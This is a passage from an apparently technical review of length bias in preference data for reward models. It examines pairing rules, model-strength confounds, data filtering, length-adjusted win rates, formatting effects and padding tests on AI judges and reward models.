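The other three ratings have mixed effects. In the honesty template that Melikidze and colleagues reproduce, a response that declines to answer or says "I don't know" gets three points out of five, while a correct and confident one gets five. Such a response probably scores low on instruction-following too, so many of the shortest responses are at a disadvantage. The truthfulness template favours shorter responses, because a longer one has more room for false statements. A binarised version that averages the four ratings, as Argilla's does, gives helpfulness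 only a quarter of the weight.

AI judges in other datasets receive less balanced instructions. When Driss and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to relabel their Arena pairs, their prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, and depth and detail as criteria, but not concision. Gemini agreed with the visitors' votes in 68.1% of pairs.

If that agreement didn't depend on which answer was longer, Gemini would choose the longer one in about 53.5% of pairs, by the calculation used earlier for reward models on HH. A higher rate would mean that Gemini disagreed with votes for the shorter answer more often than with votes for the longer one.

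### From ratings to pairs

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall and colleagues (2023) made pairs from UltraFeedback's ratings by taking the response with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They used a random response instead of the worst one to make the pairs more varied and the training task harder.

In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead paired the highest- and lowest-rated responses from UltraFeedback, and did the same with OpenAssistant's data.

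The pairing rule can change the longer-chosen rate even if the responses and ratings stay the same. Suppose that length and rating have a correlation of only 0.2 among the responses to a prompt, and that both follow a normal distribution. The formula used for PiKa in an earlier section then gives these approximate rates:

| Pairing rule | Average rating difference, in standard deviations | Longer-chosen rate |
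|---|---|---|
| Better against worse of two | 1.13 | 56% |
| Best of four against a random other | 1.37 | 58% |
| Best against worst of four | 2.06 | 62% |
| Best against worst of 30 | 4.09 | 72% |

In this example, the judge's taste is the same in every row. The longer-chosen rate rises because larger rating differences usually come with larger length differences. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a judge favours length unless you know the pairing rule.

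Real ratings don't follow a normal distribution. Melikidze and colleagues used an AI judge to rate responses to the UltraFeedback prompts out of five. Under the Zephyr rule, chosen responses averaged 4.75 points and rejected ones 3.81, a difference of 0.94. The difference was almost the same, 0.96 points, when they picked two responses at random and took the better one as chosen. Many responses score close to the maximum, so the best of four often isn't far ahead of the rest.

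Pairing the best and worst of all 30 responses gave average ratings of 4.93 and 1.61. The difference of 3.32 points is about three and a half times the difference under the Zephyr rule. If length rose linearly with rating, the average length gap would grow by the same factor, but this is an inference because the published figures are ratings, not lengths.

The number of candidates per prompt also limits how much the two responses in a pair can differ. Lee and colleagues had four responses for nearly every UltraFeedback prompt, an average of 2.82 for OpenAssistant, and usually only two for HelpSteer2. They suggest that the HelpSteer2 pairs therefore contrast less, which may be why their reward model was less accurate on that dataset. By the same reasoning, a dataset with two candidates per prompt should have a weaker length skew than one with four, even if raters favor detail equally in both.

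Ties affect UltraFeedback too. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of pairs. They used Argilla's cleaned version for their experiments. If the labels in these pairs were random and the longer response won 62% of the others, it would win 60% overall. Removing the close pairs would then raise the measured rate from 60% to 62% without changing any labels.

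Argilla averaged the separate ratings because of errors in the overall scores. Its card documents responses that scored 10, the maximum, even though GPT-4's written criticism of them was very negative. Under the Zephyr rule, such a response would be the chosen one. If poor responses tend to be short, the errors weakened the skew in the Zephyr version.

### Contrasting prompts in RLCD

RLCD uses two contrasting prompts, instead of a rater, to determine which response is chosen and which is rejected. Singhal and colleagues give an example in which the rejected response came from a prompt with an added request for unhelpful output.

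A model asked to be unhelpful can refuse, give a vague answer, change the subject or leave out details the user needs. Most of these produce a short response. A helpful answer has to address the question, which sets a rough minimum length. The contrast between the prompts should therefore shorten the rejected response more than it lengthens the chosen one.

The longer-chosen rate of 63.1% allows a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Assume that RLCD response lengths follow the log-normal model used earlier for HH and vary about as much. The median chosen response would then be 1.3 times as long as the median rejected one if the two lengths in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.5 times as long if they are uncorrelated. For responses that average 45 tokens, the difference would be roughly 13 to 18 tokens.

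The 63.1% is measured, but the claim that the rejected responses are the ones that change is an inference. Someone could test it by giving the model the same instructions without the added request and comparing the lengths of those responses with the chosen and rejected ones.

RLCD's method can make chosen responses shorter than rejected ones. Contrasting "concise" with "rambling" answers would do this. Contrasting harmless and harmful prompts might too, if the rejected response is a detailed explanation of something dangerous and the chosen one is a brief refusal.

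### Stronger models that also write more

A dataset can be skewed toward longer chosen responses simply because stronger models also write more.

Suppose that in half of the pairs in a dataset, a stronger model faces a weaker one. The stronger model writes the longer response 80% of the time. It also wins 80% of the time, whether or not its response is the longer one. The longer response is chosen if the stronger model writes more and wins, or if the weaker model writes more and wins:

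$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

In the other half of the pairs, the models are equally good and the longer response wins 50% of the time. The rate for the whole dataset is

$$0.5 \times 0.68 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.59.$$

A longer-chosen rate of 59% is about what helpful-base, Stack Exchange and Arena show, yet no rater in this example cares about length.

More generally, let $s$ be the share of pairs with a stronger and a weaker model, $u$ the probability that the stronger one writes more, and $w$ the probability that it wins. Then

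$$p = \tfrac12 + 2s\,\big(u-\tfrac12\big)\big(w-\tfrac12\big).$$

The skew disappears if the stronger model is no more likely to write the longer response ($u = 0.5$), and it reverses if the stronger model usually writes the shorter one. It also shrinks quickly as the differences between the models get smaller. If every pair had a stronger model that wrote more 60% of the time and won 65% of the time, the chosen response would be longer in only 53% of pairs. Differences between models can therefore produce a skew of the size found in real datasets only if they are large.

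This mechanism is simplest in a method that Melikidze and colleagues tested for comparison. It pairs a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model and, without using a judge, always treats the larger model's response as chosen. Here $s$ and $w$ are both 1, so the longer-chosen rate is the share of pairs in which the larger model's response is longer. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used this approach in training.

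Arena and UltraFeedback both compare models of very different ability, so the mechanism can operate in both. The TL;DR comparisons include summaries written by people and by models at different stages of training. How much of the skew the mechanism explains in any of these datasets is unknown. Arena's data is the best for measuring this because it records which model wrote each answer, so an analyst can count $u$ and $w$ for every pair of models.

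On compar:IA, differences in set-up may add to the differences between models. Termignon and colleagues explain that open-weight models at first ran without a system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to a model), while proprietary models usually had one. System prompts often cover tone and level of detail. If they made proprietary responses longer and better, votes from that period would be more skewed towards longer responses than later votes.

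Pairing a stronger writer with a weaker one can't explain the skew in every dataset. For the base part of HH, Bai and colleagues used a single model to write both replies in each pair, yet the longer reply won 58.9% of the helpful-base test pairs. Longer replies may have been more complete, or the crowdworkers may have preferred length itself.

PRISM includes both situations in one dataset. In the first turn of a conversation, participants rated responses from different models. In later turns, they compared two responses from the model they had rated highest. If the length skew came mainly from differences between models, it should be much weaker in the later turns.

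### Filtering after collection

Developers rarely use every pair they collect. Driss and colleagues removed ties and longer conversations from the Arena data, which left about 65% of the comparisons. Their published counts start from this reduced set, so they can't show whether this initial filtering changed the skew.

They did measure the effect of a later step, selecting the most useful tenth of the pairs, as described earlier. With TracIn, the chosen response was shorter in 80.6% of the selected pairs, compared with 39.9% of a random tenth. This is the clearest measured case of a processing step changing the skew, because the responses and votes stayed the same.

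TracIn kept about 20% of the pairs in which visitors had chosen the shorter answer, but only about 3% of the others, so it was six times as likely to keep a pair when the chosen answer was shorter. That ratio is about 2 for influence functions and 1.2 for TRAK.

The counts in the paper's appendix, and the caption of the graph beside them, show that the selected preferences are skewed towards shorter responses, although the main text describes a skew towards longer ones. The counts are more reliable, since they give the same result in characters and in words.

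Driss and colleagues don't explain why the methods favour these pairs, but the training loss suggests a reason. For a pair whose chosen response leads by $\Delta$ points, the gradient of the loss, which determines how strongly the pair changes the model, is

$$-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\nabla\Delta.$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong response. It is close to 0 for pairs the model ranks correctly with confidence and close to 1 for pairs it gets badly wrong. A reward model that has learned to favour longer answers will make most of its confident mistakes on pairs with a shorter chosen answer, so these pairs will tend to have large gradients.

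TracIn scores a training pair by multiplying its gradient by the target data's gradient, so pairs with large gradients get the most extreme scores. These pairs end up at the top of the ranking if the target data also pushes the model away from favouring length. TRAK rescales the gradients to reduce the influence of patterns that many pairs share, which may be why it had a weaker effect. This explanation is inferred. Comparing the lengths of the lowest-scoring pairs would help test it, because large gradients should produce extreme scores at both ends.

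On the science, mathematics and coding test, the reward models trained on the selected tenths did worse than guessing. Their loss was 1.739 with TracIn, 1.764 with influence functions and 1.023 with TRAK, while a model that gives both responses in every pair a 50% chance has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693.

The reversed length skew is a possible cause of the poor results, as Driss and colleagues suggest, but it can't be the only one. Influence functions changed the skew much less than TracIn did and still led to a slightly higher loss. Each selected tenth was also repeated until it matched the original dataset in size, so the models saw the same pairs about ten times and may have memorised them. Driss and colleagues say their count is descriptive and doesn't establish what caused the poor results. Each point comes from a single training run.

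With nine-tenths of the pairs, which left the skew almost unchanged, the loss fell to between 0.619 and 0.643.

Length limits are a more common filter. Lee and colleagues removed UltraFeedback samples of more than 10,000 characters (2.55% of the data) and OpenAssistant samples of more than 5,000 characters (3.76%). Removing so few pairs can't change the longer-chosen rate much. A rate of 60% in UltraFeedback would stay between 59.0% and 61.6%, whichever pairs the limit removed. The mean length gap is more sensitive. If the removed pairs had an average gap of 1,000 characters, they would have added about 25 characters to the mean for the whole dataset, which is more than the 16-character gap in HH.

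Licences can also filter the data. The compar:IA data is open, but Termignon and colleagues note that responses from proprietary models and some open-weight ones are available only for analysis and evaluation. A developer who wants to train on the votes has to remove every pair that contains such a response. This changes which models are compared and so, by the formula above, may change the skew. A length count on the full release may therefore not apply to the pairs that developers can train on.

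## Whether length itself earns the label: statistical controls and manipulated responses

Human raters tend to prefer longer responses, but none of the studies below shows how much of a dataset's length skew comes from a preference for length itself and how much from content that takes more words. When one team adjusted human win rates for length, the trained models' lead shrank by 15% to 57%, but such adjustments also remove the benefit of any content that needs the extra words. The evidence on AI judges is clearer because researchers have tested them on deliberately padded responses. Some judges reward the padding, while others penalize it.

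Raw length counts can't show whether raters prefer longer responses, because the way pairs are constructed can produce a length gap even if no rater cares about length. Researchers therefore either adjust for length in a regression or change the responses.

### Human win rates adjusted for length

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, people ranked summaries of Reddit posts from three models. The supervised model was trained only on example summaries. The other two were trained further with reward models, one based on human labels (RLHF) and the other on AI labels (RLAIF). Summaries averaged 132 characters for the supervised model, 161 for RLHF and 164 for RLAIF.

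For each pair of models, the paper fits a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right),$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two responses. The length-adjusted win rate is the prediction for a ratio of 1, or $\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_1)$.

| Comparison | Summaries: raw | Summaries: adjusted | Helpful dialogue: raw | Helpful dialogue: adjusted |
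|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF against supervised | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against supervised | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

In summarisation, adjusting for length cut the RLHF model's margin above a 50% win rate from 23 points to 11, so about half of that margin is associated with length. In dialogue, the margin fell only from 14 points to 11. For harmlessness, where raters judged each reply separately, the adjustment slightly raised the share of harmless replies, from 76% to 78% for RLHF and from 88% to 91% for RLAIF.

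If a 22% difference in length accounts for the fall from 73% to 61%, making a summary 10% longer raises its odds of winning by roughly 28%.

But the adjustment isn't very stable. The same paper compares RLHF with the supervised model again in an experiment on combining human and AI labels. The raw win rate there is 74%, almost the same as before, but the adjusted rate is 67% instead of 61%.

The adjusted rate also doesn't isolate a preference for length. A summary with 30 more characters can include another fact, and the regression attributes the value of that fact to length. The 61% therefore estimates how often the RLHF summary would win if it had to be as short as its rival. But if the longest summaries ramble, raters will mark them down for that, and the slope will understate any preference for length.

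The method resembles one that Stiennon and colleagues, who built the TL;DR dataset, used in 2020. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* suggests a more principled alternative, adding a term to the training loss so that all the models write summaries of similar length. Raters could then compare the models without a correction for length.

The adjustment requires two named models, so it has no direct equivalent for a preference dataset, where the order of responses is arbitrary. Separating length from content in such a dataset requires a measure of the content.

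### Formatting that comes with length

Longer answers tend to have more lists and bold text, which raters may like for their own sake. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted these features in chosen and rejected responses.

| Dataset | Labels from | Mean words, chosen against rejected | With a list | With bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 55,000-comparison release | site visitors | 191.6 against 159.8 | 38.8% against 31.7% | 7.6% against 4.5% |
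| UltraFeedback, Zephyr version | GPT-4 | 198.3 against 175.5 | 34.5% against 27.9% | 3.2% against 2.6% |
| AlpacaEval comparisons | GPT-4 | 325.4 against 239.4 | 61.7% against 50.0% | 42.8% against 16.8% |

In UltraFeedback, chosen responses are on average 13% longer than rejected ones, compared with 20% in this Arena release and 36% in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares many models with a GPT-4 reference. The earlier table of AI-labelled data did not include the UltraFeedback averages.

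A regression on length alone gives length the credit for formatting. In the simplest linear case, its slope is

$$b = \beta_{\text{length}} + \beta_{\text{list}}\,d,$$

where $\beta_{\text{length}}$ and $\beta_{\text{list}}$ are the raters' true responses to length and lists, and $d$ is the average increase in lists per extra word. The slope is positive even if raters ignore length, as long as they like lists and longer answers have more of them. Adding lists and bold text to the regression removes this error, but the length coefficient still includes the value of additional facts and explanations.

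Zhang and colleagues also made pairs that were identical except for one kind of formatting, 200 for each kind. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time. Formatting alone can therefore sway an AI judge. They didn't show these pairs to people, so the only evidence on human raters is the difference in the Arena counts.

They conclude that GPT-4 typically prefers length and most of the formatting more strongly than people do. The comparison is weak because GPT-4 and the Arena visitors judged different answers. In the UltraFeedback row, the GPT-4 labels have a smaller length gap than the Arena votes, which goes against the conclusion about length.

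### Human choices as the length gap grows

If raters liked length, a larger length gap should produce a stronger preference for the longer answer. *PARIKSHA* tests this with 21,690 comparisons in ten Indian languages. Three people judged each pair, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs separately. For both, the preference for the longer answer rose with the gap, then fell beyond 100 words. People favoured the longer answer slightly more than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time for gaps of 40 to 100 words.

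The rise could reflect a taste for length or for content, because 80 extra words usually add more content than 20. The study also compared 30 models of very different ability, so the better model may often have written more. The fall is more informative. The team limited answers to about 300 words and suspects that very long ones contained gibberish, since many of the models are weak in these languages. If so, raters were judging what the extra words contained. In *JudgmentBench*, by contrast, the lawyers' choices hardly changed with the size of the word gap.

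### Human votes with a length-matched reference

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, which includes the survey of 14 datasets discussed earlier, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) changed the answers instead of adjusting the votes. They had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in four ways: normally, concisely, in detail, and with instructions to be detailed, relevant and logical. Twenty-five people who work in technology and know language models well compared these answers with a reference answer, also by GPT-4.

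One test compared every answer with GPT-4's normal answer, which averages 364 words. The other, AdapAlpaca, compared each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word length range. The table gives the win rates.

| GPT-4's answer | People, normal reference | People, matched reference | GPT-4 as judge, normal reference | GPT-4 as judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 28.4% |
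| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 70.2% | 57.8% |

With people as judges, matching the lengths moved all three win rates about halfway to 50%. The concise answers' win rate rose from 11% to 30%, while the detailed answers' fell from 62% to 56%.

A short reference contains less information than a long one, so matching length also removes content, as the regression does. The result therefore doesn't show that half of the effect is a length preference.

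The answers are also only roughly matched for length. References in the shortest band average 146 words, but a concise answer in that band could have only 40. This may be why GPT-4's concise answers still lose 70% of the time to GPT-4 answers of supposedly similar length. The instruction to be concise could also have made the answers worse in other ways.

The halving doesn't hold for other models. When Llama3-70B wrote the concise answers, matching the reference's length raised the human win rate only from 5.7% to 7.2%, and for Qwen1.5-72B the rate fell from 9.2% to 8.6%. Detailed answers from these models did 4 to 6 points worse against a length-matched reference. The reference came from GPT-4, a stronger model, so both models were at a disadvantage even at equal length.

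### Longer clinical answers and safety

Clinicians' preferences are a useful test because an answer that looks thorough can be dangerous. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons of answers from 13 models. They also rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to +2, and a rating of −1 or lower counted as a failure.

The preferred answers were longer on average, but about 50% of the longer answers failed on accuracy, compared with 24% of the shorter ones. The figures for harmlessness were almost the same.

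These failure rates don't show that clinicians were choosing less safe answers, because long answers may respond to harder cases. Cases with longer descriptions had more accuracy failures (39% against 24%). Better evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons where the same clinician rated both answers. The chosen answer was less accurate than the rejected one in only 2.1% of them and more harmful in 4.0%. But it was no more accurate in 39% and no safer in 46%, so clinicians often chose for other reasons.

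The paper uses logistic regressions to try to identify those grounds. It measures their fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 if the predictors are no help and approaches 1 if they predict every choice correctly with near certainty. The value is 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness ratings, 0.588 for a group of "surface" features, and 0.731 for all the features together.

The surface features and the safety ratings overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improves the fit by about 0.18, and doing the reverse improves it by about 0.14. Either group could account for the remaining 0.41.

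The surface group also includes clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, and a more complete answer is often medically better. The same clinician gave the ratings and made the choice, so a clinician who liked an answer may have rated it higher on everything. Without a regression that adds length after completeness, the study can't show whether clinicians preferred answers for their length or their completeness. The paper presents these analyses as probes of possible mechanisms and doesn't claim to identify causes.

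### Whether the right length depends on the question

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that removing the effect of length everywhere would discard part of what raters want if some questions call for more detail than others. For example, they expect people to want a fuller answer to a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, but a direct answer to a question about what makes garlic spicy.

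Their reward model, ALBM, scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,l(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is a quality score trained not to correlate with length, $l$ is a score trained to follow length, and $w$ is a weight that depends only on the prompt, so the model can give length more weight for some prompts than for others.

Bu and colleagues rely most on a test that reports results separately for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" queries. They assign each query to a group based on which response the rater chose. If the chosen response was shorter, the query counts as length-neutral. The same question could fall into either group with a different pair of answers, so the grouping doesn't measure what the question requires.

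Overall accuracy gives mixed support. ALBM scored higher than an ordinary reward model on WebGPT (63.2% to 62.2%) and on rm-static, the HH release used earlier (65.1% to 63.4%). It scored lower on Stack Exchange (59.1% to 60.7%), and slightly lower with both of the other base models Bu and colleagues tried. ALBM still beat two other length corrections in all five tests. A version with the same $w$ for every prompt would show whether adapting to the prompt was responsible, but they don't report one.

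Better evidence comes from SHP, where the correlation between human ratings and length varied between forums on academia, cooking, baking and law. The forum is fixed before anyone writes an answer, so it can't depend on which answer won. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* similarly found that length mattered more after longer prompts.

If the correlation between length and preference varies by forum, the reason may be that detail is more useful in some forums than in others. An answer about tenancy law may need exceptions and deadlines that an answer about oven temperature does not. In that case, a preference for longer legal answers would not show that readers like length itself, and a single slope for the whole dataset would average quite different relationships.

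### GPT-4 as judge: desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues propose that an AI judge rewards two things. *Desirability* is the probability that the judge accepts a response, based on qualities such as correctness and consistency, and by definition doesn't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response, which they measure with conditional entropy. They assume that the quality a judge perceives is proportional to the sum:

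$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x),$$

where $z$ is the response, $x$ the prompt, $D$ desirability and $H$ information mass.

To test desirability, they changed GPT-4's answers while keeping information mass as constant as they could. One version repeated the answer three times, and another was long and full of broad, unrelated detail. With GPT-4 as judge, both lost to the normal answer more than half the time. To test information mass, they used the concise and detailed answers described above, and GPT-4 ranked detailed answers above normal ones and normal answers above concise ones.

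The repeated answer gives the clearest result, because it triples the length and adds no information. GPT-4 doesn't reward all extra words. But verbatim repetition is an obvious fault, and the penalty for it could hide a mild preference for length. The detailed answers can't reveal such a preference either, because they add information as well as words.

Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers in five length bands and compared each set with the normal answers. The last column gives AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. AlpacaEval calculates it by fitting a regression to the judge's choices and then removing the length term.

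| Mean length in words | Information mass | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 414 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 435 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 447 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 456 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Information mass rises with length at every step, so the two are hard to tell apart in ordinary answers. The win rate falls in the longest band even though information mass is highest there. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of desirability, such as weaker consistency. But they don't measure desirability separately from the judge's choices, so they could explain any unexpected fall the same way. The split helps describe why padding and detail differ, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes.

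They criticise the length-controlled rate for differing from human judgements. It is 35.2% for GPT-4's concise answers, compared with 10.8% in human votes, but this comparison is unfair because only the first figure adjusts for length. Human votes with a matched reference are a better standard, and the length-controlled rate is much closer to them, at 35.2% against 29.6% for concise answers and 54.1% against 56.0% for detailed ones. The gap is larger for the detailed, relevant and logical answers, at 49.4% against 58.9%.

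In this experiment, GPT-4 was no more sensitive to detail than people were. The win rates for detailed and concise answers differed by 50 percentage points when GPT-4 judged and by 51 when people did.

### Padding tests for AI judges and reward models

An early padding test repeated some of the items in answers written as lists. According to Saito and colleagues, whose own experiments are described below, this fooled GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model more than 90% of the time and GPT-4 less than 10% of the time.

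*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses subtler changes and adds a control. In one set of pairs, the longer response contains filler. In the other, the shorter response is truncated, so the longer one is more complete. A judge that judges by content should choose the shorter response in the first set and the longer one in the second. The scores below are positive when a judge favours the padded response and negative when it favours the shorter one.

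| Judge | Score on padded pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

All five judges chose the complete response in 88% to 100% of the truncated pairs. Llama and the Gemini models therefore penalised missing content but also rewarded filler, which is the best evidence here of a true length preference. Claude Sonnet 4 penalised both missing content and padding. A dataset's skew could differ considerably depending on which of these models labelled it. All five date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores may not describe newer judges.

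Reward models also differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a language model to make correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at least two to three times longer without changing the answers. It then measured how often reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one.

An older model based on DeBERTa did this 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The other four did better with concise solutions. Of those four, a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI had the largest difference, with 81.2% for concise solutions and 56.2% for verbose ones.

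After the paper's correction for length, the DeBERTa model scored about 46% with either kind of solution. It had apparently been relying on length and could hardly identify a correct answer without it. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on verbose solutions rose to 75.5%, so its bias against length had been making it less accurate.

Three of the four models that did better with concise solutions come from Skywork, whose reward model labelled PiKa, but PiKa's chosen responses are longer than its rejected ones. That difference may reflect a preference for their content rather than length itself, although a model that gives wordy arithmetic lower scores could still favour length in medicine or engineering.

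### AI choices compared with human choices

Padding tests assume that the extra words are worthless. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) avoids that assumption by using human choices as the standard.

Saito and colleagues first had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel post about Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a draw if the verdict changed. GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers and almost always did so when the difference was large, though the pattern varied between prompts. They point out that the longer answers may have been better, so this experiment can't establish a bias.

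Saito and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge HH conversations that people had already labelled. People tended to choose the longer reply. GPT-4 often agreed with them when they had chosen the longer reply, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues' verbosity score measures this difference, on the same principle as the LB measure defined earlier. The score is 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

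As with the reward models tested on HH, mistakes in the human labels can account for part of such a difference. Suppose that the longer reply is better in 66% of pairs and that raters identify the better reply 75% of the time. They will choose the longer reply in 58% of pairs, which is the rate in rm-static. A judge who always picked the better reply would agree with the raters in 85% of the pairs where they chose the longer reply and in 61% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. The difference is about 25 points even though this judge ignores length. Label mistakes could account for some of GPT-4's score in the same way.

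The score also leaves out any length preference that GPT-4 shares with people. Saito and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether AI labels can replace human ones, but the shared preference is the relevant part for explaining the length skew in human-labelled data.

*AudioJudge* (2025) controls for quality by using pairs of spoken answers that people rated as equally good. Every AI judge it tested favoured the longer answer, so the judges leaned further towards length than people did on the same pairs. But a tie doesn't guarantee equal content. If people like length, they may rate two answers as equal when the longer one is slightly worse.

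Bharadwaj and colleagues combine altered responses with human judgement. A language model rewrites a response to strengthen one feature, then rewrites the result to remove that feature. Because the model has rewritten both texts in the pair, a general effect of rewriting is less likely to favour one of them. In *JudgmentBench*, by contrast, only the weaker piece was rewritten.

People then judge 100 of these pairs for each feature. The *skew rate* is how often a reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, and the *miscalibration rate* is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Comparing the model with people allows for the possibility that they have good reason to prefer the longer version. With 100 pairs, the human preference has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the test can detect a strong length preference but could miss one that raises the longer-chosen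 rate from 50% to 55%.
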